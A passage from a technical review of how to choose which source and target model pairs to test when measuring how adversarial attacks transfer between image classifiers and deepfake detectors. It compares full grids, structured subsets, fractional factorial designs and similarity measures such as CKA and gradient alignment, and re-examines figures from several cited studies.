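Part of the success rate in C5 and C7 may also come from mistakes that the detectors would have made without an attack. Serrano and colleagues count every attacked image that the detector gets wrong, and the detectors were already much less accurate on unattacked Celeb-DF-V2 images. This probably doesn't explain why adversarial training raised the success rate, because the adversarially trained detectors did slightly better than the normal ones on those images.

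The published AMR values for the single-attack strategies also need correcting. For PGD training in C5, Serrano and colleagues report an AMR of +10.3%. That figure compares the average rate across all three attacks after training (58.4%) with the rate for PGD alone before training (65.1%). Using the three-attack average both before and after training gives an AMR of −10.2%, so PGD training made the detectors more vulnerable overall. For FPBA training, the same correction changes the AMR in C5 from −4.4% to +10.4%.

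### Changing one property at a time

Mamede and colleagues designed their 60 deepfake detectors for matched comparisons. They combined six network designs, or backbones, with two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. Three backbones were convolutional networks and three were transformers. Each detector was first pretrained on either everyday photographs or face recognition, then trained on swapped faces, faces with altered movements, fully synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four types. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors for each attack.

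To measure the effect of sharing a backbone, the team first divided the pairs into groups. Within a group, all the sources have the same pretraining and training data as each other, and so do all the targets. In one group, for example, the sources were all pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained on swapped faces, while the targets were all pretrained on face recognition and then trained on edited faces. With six backbones on each side, the group contains 36 pairs, including six that share a backbone and 30 that do not.

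The team subtracted the average success rate of the 30 pairs from that of the six, then averaged this difference over all the groups:

effect = average over groups of (mean ASR of pairs that share the property − mean ASR of pairs that do not)

There are ten combinations of pretraining and training data, which gives 100 possible groups. In ten of these, the sources and targets match in both respects, so a pair that also shared a backbone would be a detector paired with itself. The team left those ten groups out and used the other 90. It measured the other properties in the same way, and the results were as follows, in percentage points:

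| Property shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Type of network, but not the exact backbone | 3.73 | 7.12 |

AutoAttack is a standard package of attacks, and CW-EOT is the slow attack that looks for changes that survive small shifts and rotations. All eight effects were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

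The factors that make transfer more likely differ between the two attacks. With AutoAttack, sharing a backbone matters most, and sharing training data adds only about three points. With CW-EOT, pretraining and training data both matter more than the backbone. A team that ran only AutoAttack could have concluded that keeping its training data secret would make little difference.

No group of detectors was consistently the better source. Mamede and colleagues compared transfer in both directions between transformers and convolutional networks, between detectors with the two kinds of pretraining, and between detectors trained on broad and narrow data. None of the differences was significant for either attack. Researchers therefore can't replace the grid with a simple rule such as always using transformers as sources.

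The best attack can also depend on the pair of source and target models. In most of the tests in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), a many-step version of FGSM transferred better than the one-step version, especially between similar networks. Between two VGG models, the many-step version succeeded more than 90% of the time. But the one-step version transferred better from VGG models to ResNets and DenseNets. Someone who picked the attack by testing similar networks would have chosen the weaker one for these targets.

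### Objections to the full grid

The main finding about architecture from DUMB and DUMBer also holds for a larger and newer set of models. This matters because one objection to running every combination is that it is practical only with small, old models. DUMB and DUMBer use three older networks on two-class tasks, which Alecci and colleagues acknowledge are far from real conditions. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested every pair among 69 image classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers. All had similar accuracy on ImageNet, so differences in accuracy could not explain much of the variation in transfer.

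Hwang and colleagues described each model by 13 design features and found that the basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, best predicted transfer. The success rates here are approximate, converted from averages they report on a logarithmic scale. Attacks succeeded about 68% of the time between copies of the same network that started training from different random weights. When the copies were trained with different methods, the rate was 26% for a ResNet and 31% for a transformer. Across all 69 architectures, it was 15%. Architecture had the largest effect, but training also made a big difference, and DUMB varies only some aspects of training.

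Full grids may also rely on weak attacks, because strong ones take too much computation to run on every source. Only one of the seven attacks in DUMB was designed to transfer. Hwang and colleagues used ordinary PGD for their grid, but its results correlated highly with those from AutoAttack and several other methods, including attacks designed to transfer. An attack that needs little computation can therefore often identify the source-target pairs with high transfer.

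Success rates can differ even when they are highly correlated, so the overall rates in a grid still depend on the choice of attacks. DeepFool and Square account for 46.69% of the negative results in DUMBer. Without those two attacks, the share of assessments in which adversarial training backfired would fall from 20.53% to about 15.3%.

The correlation may also be weaker when models differ in their training data. Hwang and colleagues excluded models trained on extra datasets, so their grid provides little evidence about the effects of pretraining or data. In Mamede and colleagues' study, the effects of these two properties differed most between attacks. An attack that takes little compute may be good enough for comparing architectures, but the evidence for using one to compare training data is much weaker.

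The most serious objection is that a complete grid covers only the models researchers include. Curl and colleagues tested transfer only within each type of network, so their 3,500 cells leave out all 24 ordered pairs between a convolutional network and a transformer. Judging by the other studies, transfer would probably be lowest for these pairs.

The models in that study were also a poor match for the task. On a set of chest X-rays, attacks between transformers succeeded 100% of the time, while attacks between different convolutional networks succeeded 52.8% of the time. Curl and colleagues suggest this is because one X-ray can show several diseases. But they counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success. Models without medical training may have given many of those wrong answers before the attack too, and running more combinations of the same models would not solve this.

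DUMBer lacks adversarially trained source models. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) tested nine attacks on 181 models and found that leaving out defended sources can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. They would have preferred to use every defended model as a source, but judged that this would take too much computation.

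Researchers can also make matched comparisons without filling the whole grid. When Mamede and colleagues removed any one backbone or training set and repeated their analysis, the ranking of the main effects stayed the same. Leaving out one backbone from the start would have given them 50 detectors and reduced the ordered pairs per attack, including white-box pairs, from 3,600 to 2,500. Each group in the backbone comparison has 36 pairs but needs only one pair that shares a backbone and one that does not. Running a random selection of each kind would make the estimate less precise but not systematically wrong.

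The argument about unexpected failures is harder to answer. A smaller grid can estimate the average effect of a property well and still miss a pair of models between which attacks transfer unusually often. Researchers can't make sure the smaller grid includes such pairs, because they don't know which pairs these are until they have tested them.

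## The case for a structured subset

Researchers who can't run a full grid can test a small, planned subset of it. They choose which properties to compare, such as architecture or training method, and pick the fewest models that still let them tell the effects of those properties apart. Most of the pairs they skip would have repeated comparisons already in the subset. In a poorly chosen subset, two properties may vary together, so that nobody can tell which one caused a result, or a property may not vary at all among the source models or among the target models.

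Two studies from late 2025 tested a structured subset of source-target pairs. They agree on which source models produce the most effective attacks against defended models, but not against ordinary ones.

### 128 pairs out of 5,184

Awad and colleagues tested 128 of the 5,184 ordered source-target pairs among their 72 models, or 2.5%. The eight sources were the standard and adversarially trained versions of three convolutional networks (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2) and one transformer (ViT-Tiny), each a small member of a different model family. The 16 targets were both versions of eight other architectures, most of them much larger.

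The team attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with MIG at a budget of 16/255 and recorded each target's accuracy afterwards, so lower accuracy means stronger transfer. The first row of the table shows accuracy without an attack, averaged from their figures for the individual targets.

| Source | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.28% | 64.32% |
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
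| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.16% accuracy and conclude that adversarially trained models are especially good at attacking one another. That figure is low partly because the targets were less accurate before the attack. Adversarially trained sources reduce accuracy by almost the same amount for standard targets (51.7 percentage points) and adversarially trained targets (51.2). Standard sources reduce it by 45.4 points for standard targets and 16.2 for adversarially trained ones.

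The subset includes every combination of source and target training, so it can separate their effects. Adversarially trained sources did 20.6 points more damage than standard ones, averaged over both kinds of target. Adversarially trained targets lost 14.8 fewer points than standard ones, averaged over both kinds of source. The two factors also interact, since targets lost an average of 48.3 points when source and target had the same kind of training and 34.0 when they differed, a difference of 14.3. This interaction arises because standard sources did much less damage to adversarially trained targets than the other three combinations produced.

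The subset can't separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of using it as a source or a target. The four source architectures have between 3.5 and 8.1 million weights, while seven of the eight target architectures have between 20 and 119 million. Awad and colleagues list model capacity among the factors their design isolates, but they tested transfer almost entirely from small models to large ones. The results would look the same if adversarially trained sources had an advantage only in that direction. Using two small and two large architectures as sources, and an equal mix as targets, would have separated the two effects with the same number of source-target pairs, although crafting adversarial examples on the large models would have taken longer.

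Some of the comparisons between architectures also rest on very little data. For each combination of training types, the subset has 21 pairs between convolutional networks and only one between transformers. When both transformers were adversarially trained, the target's remaining accuracy was 6.90% in the full results table but 11.95% in the text.

Training type may also be confounded with training recipe. Awad and colleagues downloaded the standard models and trained the adversarial versions themselves, using one recipe for all the convolutional networks and another for the transformers. Models that share a recipe may share weaknesses for that reason alone. To rule this out, a study needs defended models from many different teams.

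### Choosing sources by rank

Fenaux and colleagues used such a collection. They took 92 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers built to resist attacks, and added 98 ordinary models. Each model classifies either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images. For each dataset, they ranked the defended models by accuracy under a direct attack with AutoAttack and used the worst, median and best as sources. For ordinary sources, they used the models named in each attack's original paper or a default set.

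With nine attacks, four kinds of source and 163 targets, this comes to 5,868 results. Running every ordered pair within each dataset would have taken about 148,000. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost, averaged over the nine attacks:

| Source | CIFAR-10, ordinary targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, ordinary targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
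| Ordinary | 71.43 | 2.54 | 33.21 | 1.70 |
| Worst defended | 14.72 | 7.15 | 5.36 | 3.41 |
| Median defended | 20.85 | 9.00 | 8.16 | 4.22 |
| Best defended | 22.23 | 8.27 | 7.75 | 4.38 |

Attacks work best when the source and target models are both ordinary or both defended. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the strongest attack from an ordinary source lowered accuracy by 4.61 points, while the strongest from a defended source lowered it by 17.19, or 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the same comparison gives a factor of about 2.2.

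These ratios exclude the mistakes that the targets made before the attack. Including those mistakes gives error rates of 16.89% and 29.47% on CIFAR-10 and lowers the factor to 1.7. An attacker with only ordinary sources would still seem much less dangerous than one who also has defended sources.

Three models may not represent all the defended sources, so Fenaux and colleagues checked their choice on CIFAR-10. They divided the remaining defended models into ten groups by robustness, picked one at random from each group, and used it to attack all the other defended models. This took about as many cells as the main experiment. For each attack, they calculated the correlation between the source's robustness and the attack's success. Because all nine correlations fell between −0.5 and 0.5, they concluded that the source's robustness matters little.

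Ten models are too few to support that firmly. If the measured correlation is 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. A correlation also measures only how well a straight line fits, so it could be close to zero if moderately robust sources did best and both extremes did worse. The check didn't include ordinary targets or ImageNet models either.

The team dropped another nine models entirely because of technical problems. Five of them were ordinary ImageNet models. One attack, LGV, continues to train the source model before attacking it, which some architectures did not allow. Other models ran out of memory on at least one attack. A model that can't serve as a source for one attack can usually still be a target for images made on other models. Such exclusions can bias a subset if the excluded architectures are unusually easy or hard to attack.

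Awad and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. Fenaux and colleagues used three defended sources that can differ in architecture and type of defence as well as in robustness, but their sample of defended targets was much broader, with 66 CIFAR-10 models.

### Why the studies disagree about ordinary targets

Two studies agree closely on defended targets. Awad and colleagues found that attacks built on adversarially trained sources did about three times as much damage to adversarially trained targets as attacks built on standard sources. Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks built on defended sources did 2 to 3.5 times as much damage to defended targets as those built on ordinary sources, depending on the dataset and the source. Their models came from many research papers, so a shared training recipe is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

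Wang and colleagues found the same pattern at a budget of 4/255. PGD attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. Between adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, the average success rate was 5.8%. That is still low, but these models also resist direct attack, with white-box success rates between 14.2% and 42.0%.

Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained sources did more damage to ordinary targets than ordinary sources did, by 51.7 points to 45.4. The adversarially trained source did better in 27 of 32 comparisons that kept the source architecture and the ordinary target the same. Three of the five exceptions paired closely related architectures, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite, by a much wider margin. Ordinary sources did 71.43 points of damage to ordinary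 CIFAR-10 targets, while even the best defended source did only 22.23.

The studies differ in attack budget. Awad and colleagues used 16/255, while Fenaux and colleagues used 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A test by Wang and colleagues shows how much the budget can matter. They attacked four systems that answer questions about pictures and differ only in their image encoder. One used CLIP, an ordinary model, and the other three used adversarially trained models. Attacks from the adversarially trained encoders succeeded against CLIP between 0.8% and 2.4% of the time at 4/255, and between 28.2% and 31.0% of the time at 16/255. Attacks from CLIP on the other three succeeded less than 1% of the time at both budgets.

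A larger perturbation budget therefore helps attacks from adversarially trained sources transfer to ordinary targets. But this test included only one ordinary encoder, so it can't show whether another ordinary source would have done better. Wang and colleagues' results with classifiers suggest the answer depends on the attack. At 16/255, PGD from an adversarially trained Swin-B, a transformer, fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for PGD from an ordinary ResNet-50. However, OPS, an attack designed to transfer, reached 95.5% from an ordinary ConvNeXt-B.

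The strength of the adversarial training matters too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained source models against perturbations of different sizes and used them to attack ordinary targets. Transfer improved with light adversarial training, then worsened as training became stronger. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) had already used slightly robust sources for targeted attacks, which try to make a model give one particular wrong answer.

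Zhang and colleagues also compared standard and adversarially trained sources at three attack budgets, training each source with three random seeds. The table shows PGD success rates averaged over four targets. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Source | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 55.2% | 81.1% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 57.0% | 86.9% | 96.8% |
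| ImageNette | Standard | 11.3% | 27.1% | 59.1% |
| ImageNette | Adversarially trained | 16.6% | 58.1% | 97.1% |

The adversarially trained source did better on average at every budget, even 4/255. A small budget alone therefore does not explain why defended sources did so badly in Fenaux and colleagues' study.

Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by two properties of the source. One is smoothness, which describes how little the gradient changes when the image changes slightly. On a smooth model, the direction that an attack finds stays useful over a longer distance. Near a point where the loss is lowest, a perturbation δ can raise the loss by about

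½ · σ · ‖δ‖²

σ is the largest curvature of the loss, so a smaller σ means a smoother model. Adversarial training penalises the rise in loss caused by perturbing the input, so it also reduces σ.

The other property is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the source's gradient and the target's:

S = (∇ₓL_source · ∇ₓL_target) / (‖∇ₓL_source‖ · ‖∇ₓL_target‖)

When S is close to 1, a change that raises the source's loss also raises the target's. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, light adversarial training made the source much smoother and reduced its similarity to ordinary targets only a little. Stronger training added little smoothness, because the model was already smooth, but similarity kept falling. They suggest that similarity falls because the source learns from images that look less and less like the target's.

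This also fits the results on defended targets. Wang and colleagues mapped where in an image each classifier is sensitive to small changes, then compared the maps. The similarity was near zero between ordinary and adversarially trained models but positive among the adversarially trained ones. A strongly trained source may therefore become less similar to ordinary targets while remaining similar to defended ones.

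The sources in the two disputed studies probably fall on different parts of this curve. Awad and colleagues trained theirs against perturbations of 2/255. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, so developers have reason to train them against much larger perturbations. Zhang and colleagues' sources seem closer to the 2/255 models. An example command in their code, which appears on Ecosyste.ms' *TransferAttackSurrogates* page, limits the perturbation to a total (Euclidean) length of 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per colour value if spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

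LGV, the attack that continues to train its source, provides more evidence. It was the only attack that worked well from defended sources to ordinary CIFAR-10 targets. The targets lost 85.91 points with the median source and 89.50 with the best, compared with averages of 20.85 and 22.23 across all nine attacks. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training makes the source less robust. If so, LGV may turn a strongly trained source into a lightly trained one.

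Among their three defended CIFAR-10 sources, the least robust did the least damage to ordinary targets, although the curve would suggest the reverse. Other differences between the models may explain this. The comparison also favours ordinary sources, because the attacks' developers had chosen many of them for their own tests.

Training strength is still the most likely explanation for most of the disagreement, with the attack budget adding to it. Zhang and colleagues found that the best amount of adversarial training changed with both the dataset and the attack budget. The results from a subset that classifies sources only as adversarially trained or not will therefore depend on which adversarially trained models it includes. Adding a strongly trained version of each source architecture to Awad and colleagues' subset would have raised the sources from 8 to 12 and the pairs from 128 to 192,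 which is still less than 4% of their full grid.

### What a missing group of models can hide

DUMBer and the deepfake study by Serrano and colleagues include adversarially trained models among their targets but not among their sources. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* also includes defended models among its targets, but all four source models for its ensemble attacks had ordinary training.

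In Awad and colleagues' results, testing only standard sources would have suggested that adversarial training was an effective defence. With those sources, standard targets lost 45.4 points of accuracy and adversarially trained targets lost 16.2, a reduction of 64%. With adversarially trained sources, the losses were 51.7 and 51.2 points, a reduction of only 1%.

The budget of 16/255 makes this an extreme case. At 8/255, ordinary CIFAR-10 targets lost 92.45 points under the strongest attack in Fenaux and colleagues' study, and defended ones lost 17.19, even with defended sources available. At that budget, leaving out defended sources exaggerates how well a defence works, but the defence is still worth having. The mitigation rates in DUMBer and in Serrano and colleagues' study are probably too favourable for the same reason, but the size of the error can't be determined from either study.

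The medical-imaging study by Curl and colleagues has a different gap, since it omits pairs between convolutional networks and transformers. Black-box attacks between transformers succeeded 91.1% to 93.4% of the time. Success varied more by target among the convolutional networks, where attacks succeeded at least 81.2% of the time against Inception-v3 but no more than 73.5% against ResNet50.

A grid that pairs only models of the same type can't show a hospital using a ResNet50 how exposed it is to an attacker with a transformer. Awad and colleagues' results suggest that guessing from same-type pairs would be risky. Among their standard models, target accuracy averaged 27.3% when the source and target were both convolutional, 41.1% when the source was a transformer and the targets were convolutional, and 52.4% when the sources were convolutional and the target was a transformer.

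Curl and colleagues could have filled the gap without making any new images. They had already made attacks on all seven models for every dataset, budget and method, and had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Testing each set on the models of the other type would have added 3,360 results.

They could also have saved tests by using fewer budgets. They used five, from 2/255 to 32/255, but the black-box success rate rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% for convolutional networks and stayed between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. With two budgets, a complete grid of all seven models would have needed 2,744 tests, fewer than the 3,500 they ran.

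The flat rates also cast doubt on the measurements. Making a perturbation 16 times larger would normally make an attack much more successful. Here it made so little difference that it adds to the suspicion that these models, which had no medical training, were often wrong before the attack.

### Sixteen cells instead of sixty-four

Fractional factorial design is a general method for choosing a subset so that particular effects remain separate. It starts with a list of factors, which are the properties that vary, and usually gives each one two levels. A transfer grid could have six:

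| | Source | Target | Level +1 | Level −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A | B | ResNet | VGG |
| Training pictures | C | D | Google | Bing |
| Training method | E | F | standard | adversarial |

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sources and 8 possible targets, so a full grid has 64 cells for each attack.

If the levels are written as +1 and −1, the product AB is +1 when the source and target have the same architecture and −1 when they don't. The effect of matching the architecture is therefore the average result in cells where AB = +1 minus the average where AB = −1. In the same way, CD gives the effect of matching the pictures, and EF gives the effect of matching the training method.

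To run a quarter of the grid, researchers choose A, B, C and D freely, which gives 16 combinations, and calculate the other two factors:

E = ABC and F = BCD

For example, suppose a ResNet source (A = +1) and a VGG target (B = −1) both trained on Google pictures (C = D = +1). Then E = −1 and F = −1, so both models must have adversarial training. Working through all 16 combinations pairs each source with two targets:

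| Source | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Google, standard | ResNet, Google, standard | ResNet, Bing, adversarial |
| ResNet, Google, adversarial | VGG, Google, adversarial | VGG, Bing, standard |
| ResNet, Bing, standard | VGG, Google, standard | VGG, Bing, adversarial |
| ResNet, Bing, adversarial | ResNet, Google, adversarial | ResNet, Bing, standard |
| VGG, Google, standard | VGG, Google, adversarial | VGG, Bing, standard |
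| VGG, Google, adversarial | ResNet, Google, standard | ResNet, Bing, adversarial |
| VGG, Bing, standard | ResNet, Google, adversarial | ResNet, Bing, standard |
| VGG, Bing, adversarial | VGG, Google, standard | VGG, Bing, adversarial |

Every level of every factor appears in eight cells, and each target appears twice. The three match effects can be told apart because, for example, the pictures also match in exactly four of the eight cells where the architectures match.

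The price is that some effects become aliased, which means that the 16 cells can't distinguish them. Since E = ABC, and multiplying any factor by itself gives +1, CE = C × ABC = AB. The same algebra gives CD = BF and EF = AD. Each match effect is therefore mixed with an unrelated interaction:

| Match effect | Aliased with |
|---|---|
| AB: same architecture | CE: source pictures and source training |
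| CD: same pictures | BF: target architecture and target training |
| EF: same training method | AD: source architecture and target pictures |

In the list of pairs, every row with matching architectures has as its source either a standard model trained on Google pictures or an adversarially trained model trained on Bing pictures. The other rows use adversarially trained Google models or standard Bing models. Suppose adversarial training made Google-trained models worse sources and Bing-trained models better ones. The rows with matching architectures would then contain the better source for each image set, and matching the architecture would appear to help even if it made no difference.

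Researchers have to judge whether each unwanted interaction is likely to be small. It seems reasonable to assume this for AD, because there is no obvious reason why the source's architecture should interact with the target's pictures. BF, the interaction between the target's architecture and adversarial training, is more worrying. In Awad and colleagues' data, adversarial training reduced the average loss by 15.8 points for convolutional targets but only 8.5 for the single transformer target. An interaction of that size would shift the estimated effect of matching pictures by about 3.6 points, which is more than the entire 3.2-point effect of sharing training data that Mamede and colleagues measured under AutoAttack.

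A second set of 16 cells can settle such doubts. If researchers keep E = ABC but change the other rule to F = −BCD, the combined 32 cells separate CD from BF and EF from AD, though AB is still mixed with CE. The researchers already have the attacked images, so they only need to run more tests.

Smaller samples also make the estimates less precise. If the random errors in the cells were independent, using a quarter of the cells would double the standard error of each effect. The design does not directly measure the other 48 pairs, although researchers may be able to predict their results.

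The fraction often saves little computation, because it still includes all eight sources. Researchers have to train the same eight models and craft the same eight sets of images for each attack. With ten-step PGD, crafting an image takes about as much computation as 30 forward passes. Testing it takes eight forward passes in the full grid and two in the fraction, so the total falls from 38 to 32, or by 16%. With a slow attack such as CW-EOT, the saving is negligible. The design is much more useful when each cell needs its own crafting run, as in hybrid attacks that adapt to the target, because it then reduces the crafting by three-quarters.

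To reduce crafting for ordinary transfer attacks, researchers can use a different fraction with fewer sources. One option is

E = AC and F = −BD

This design pairs each of four sources with each of four targets, which again makes 16 cells. It halves the work of crafting adversarial examples. The targets are the four models that aren't sources, so there are no white-box cells to inflate the match effects, whereas the first design has two. The three match effects can also be estimated separately from one another and from every other two-factor interaction.

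The drawback is that the effects of the source's own properties become harder to identify. Because E = AC, an apparent difference between standard and adversarially trained sources could come from an interaction between architecture and pictures. This fraction suits a study of how much an attacker gains by correctly guessing the target's architecture, pictures or training, but it is a poor choice for finding out which kind of model makes the best source.

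## The case for choosing models by similarity and predicting the rest

Researchers could run far fewer cells if they could predict how well attacks transfer between two models. If similar models share weaknesses, a few sources, some similar to the target and some not, could represent all the sources an attacker might have. Researchers could then estimate the results for the remaining cells from the ones they had run.

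This approach needs a measure of similarity that predicts transfer and a way to estimate the untested cells. So far, measures based on gradients have better support than the one based on networks' internal features. Simple statistical models can fill in scattered gaps fairly well, but they can be badly wrong about a kind of source-target pair that nobody has tested.

### Centered kernel alignment

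Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two network layers treat the same images as alike. Researchers run a set of images through both networks, record how strongly each neuron in the two layers responds, and subtract each neuron's average. For each layer, they then multiply the responses to every pair of images and add up the products. This gives one table per layer, K and L, with a row and a column for each image. In its simplest (linear) version, CKA is

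CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / ( √Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose layer A has one neuron, layer B has two, and their responses to three images, after subtracting the averages, are as follows:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A, neuron 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer B, neuron 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer B, neuron 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

K has the rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). L has the rows (2, −2, 0), (−2, 4, −2) and (0, −2, 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 4. The square roots of the sums of squared entries are 2 for K and 6.32 for L, so CKA = 4 / 12.65 = 0.32. Layer B contains everything that layer A does and would score 1 without its second neuron, which lowers the score because it responds more strongly than its first.

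### Choosing sources by threshold

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using CKA to choose source models for testing a model before its release. They argue that nobody can test every possible source, and that testing a second source with the same weaknesses as the first adds little. Mapping those weaknesses directly is infeasible, so they use CKA as a stand-in.

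Their rule requires at least three sources, including at least one with a CKA of about 0.55 or more to the model under test and at least one with about 0.35 or less. They suggest five or more sources would be better. They would then use a regression to estimate risk from the test results, but they report no experiment and do not specify the regression's inputs, the data to fit it on, or how to check it.

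The rule also uses only each source's similarity to the target. Two sources that both score 0.35 against the target could be nearly identical to each other, in which case the second would add little. Checking the similarity between sources as well would prevent this.

The thresholds come from an earlier study, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 convolutional networks and found CKA scores between 0.32 and 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The two thresholds, 0.35 and 0.55, are therefore about two standard deviations from the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about four of the 190 pairs would be above 0.55 and about four below 0.35. Four pairs include at most eight networks, so most of the 20 would have no source that met the high threshold.

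The scores are so close together partly because the study seems to have averaged over every pair of layers, including one network's first layer with the other's last. Individual pairs scored from 0.02 to 0.99, and averaging hides most of that variation. The most similar networks by this measure were SqueezeNet1_1 and MNASNet0_5, which have different designs.

Klause and Bunzel therefore also tried a score that compares only layers at similar depths. Its values ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 and were high within the VGG, ResNet and RegNet families, but it predicted transfer no better than ordinary CKA. Cox and Bunzel later suggested thresholds of 0.7 and 0.45 for this score.

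### Whether CKA predicts transfer

Klause and Bunzel tested 14 attack settings between the 20 networks. For each source and attack, they calculated four kinds of correlation between CKA and the success rate on the other networks. No attack showed a consistent relationship. They found signs of one for AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets, but none for the ResNets or RegNets. Even the high correlations for AlexNet meant little, because its success rates as a source varied by only seven percentage points.

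They then trained a decision tree, which predicts a number by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs. The inputs were the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. They trained it on 80% of the results and tested it on the rest. The table shows its performance on untargeted attacks, compared with always guessing the average success rate:

| Attacks | Change in squared error | Predictions within one point |
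|---|---|---|
| Black-box | −95.3% | 73.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner (C&W) | −94.3% | 71.1% |
| White-box | +33.7% | 3.5% |
| PGD and FGSM | +18.7% | 1.3% |
| All | +24.8% | 3.6% |

Cox and Bunzel cite this study as evidence that CKA can estimate the success of black-box attacks. "Black-box" here means that the attack uses only the source's outputs, as Square does. But an attacker who owns the source can use its gradients, as PGD and FGSM do, and for those attacks the tree did worse than guessing the average.

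The good results may not depend on similarity either. The number of layers often identifies a network, and the random split put the same networks in the training and test data, so the tree could have learned each target's usual success rate without using CKA. A developer with a new model needs predictions for a target absent from the training data, and testing such predictions would require leaving whole networks out of training.

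The success rates are puzzling. Direct attacks succeeded about 87% of the time, yet most transferred attacks succeeded 89% to 94% of the time. Untargeted PGD had the lowest transfer rate, at 46%, while the targeted version, which is normally harder, reached 75%. SqueezeNet and AlexNet, the least accurate classifiers on ordinary images, seemed the hardest to fool.

This pattern would make sense if the transfer figures were the share of images that the target still classified correctly. Klause and Bunzel do not describe them that way, so this is only a suspicion. It would explain why the tree did so well on some attacks, because an attack that hardly transfers leaves the target close to its normal accuracy, which depends only on the target.

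### Predicting transfer from gradients

Gradients have a more direct connection to transfer, because most attacks follow them. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a prediction by assuming that the target's loss changes in a straight line over the small distance the attack covers. If ε limits the total (Euclidean) length of the perturbation, the best attack on the source moves a distance ε along the source's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

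Δℓ ≈ ε · G · S

G is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small input changes. S is the gradient similarity defined earlier, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack has S = 1, so S gives a transferred attack's effect as a fraction of the direct attack's. With ε = 0.5 and G = 4, a direct attack raises the loss by 2, while an attack from a source with S = 0.3 raises it by 0.6.

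The third quantity is the variance of the source model's loss, meaning how much the loss at a given input changes when the source is retrained on a different sample of data. If it changes a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of one training run that the target does not share.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits and Android malware. They trained several kinds of classifier, each in a simple version and a complex one. On the digits:

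- **Gradient size:** Within each kind of classifier, the simpler version had smaller gradients and resisted direct attack better. The comparison failed across kinds. One logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all but was not the most vulnerable.
- **Gradient similarity:** This correlated significantly with the target's error under transferred attack, divided by its error under direct attack.
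- **Loss variance:** Sources with lower variance produced attacks that transferred better. Like gradient size, it is comparable only within one kind of classifier.

Some targets, such as random forests, have no gradients to measure. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were easy to fool on the digits. One tree decided between an 8 and a 9 by checking whether a pixel's brightness exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

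Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, measured gradient similarity between deep networks trained on CIFAR-10. They saved checkpoints of five source networks after each epoch and used checkpoints from different stages of training to attack fully trained targets. For every source-target pair, higher gradient similarity was associated with stronger transfer (p < 0.001).

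However, gradient similarity did not always predict transfer. Sources worked best partway through training, and after that transfer often got worse while gradient similarity stayed high. Attacks from a partly trained ResNet18 reduced another ResNet18's accuracy to 2.23%, compared with 15.63% for attacks from a fully trained one. The partly trained sources had less curved loss functions, so attacks were less likely to get stuck on a peak that the target did not share.

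Miller and Vosoughi combined gradient similarity, curvature and a separate constant for each source model in a regression. It explained 68% of the variation in accuracy after attack, so its errors were typically 57% as large as those from always guessing the average. They fitted it to results they already had, so its predictions for new networks would probably be worse.

### Sensitivity maps

Wang and colleagues wanted a measure that would also work for purifiers, some of which have no usable gradients. For a classifier, their sensitivity map labels each colour value in an image with the sign of its gradient (+1 or −1), or with 0 if the gradient's magnitude is no larger than 0.00001. They compare two maps by cosine similarity and average the result over 100 images.

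For a purifier, the method adds random noise to the image five times and measures how the output changes. A colour value gets 0 if its output never moves by more than 2/255. It gets −1 if the output always moves in the same direction by more than that, even though the noise pushed the input both ways. All other values get +1, which marks places where an attacker may still be able to influence the output.

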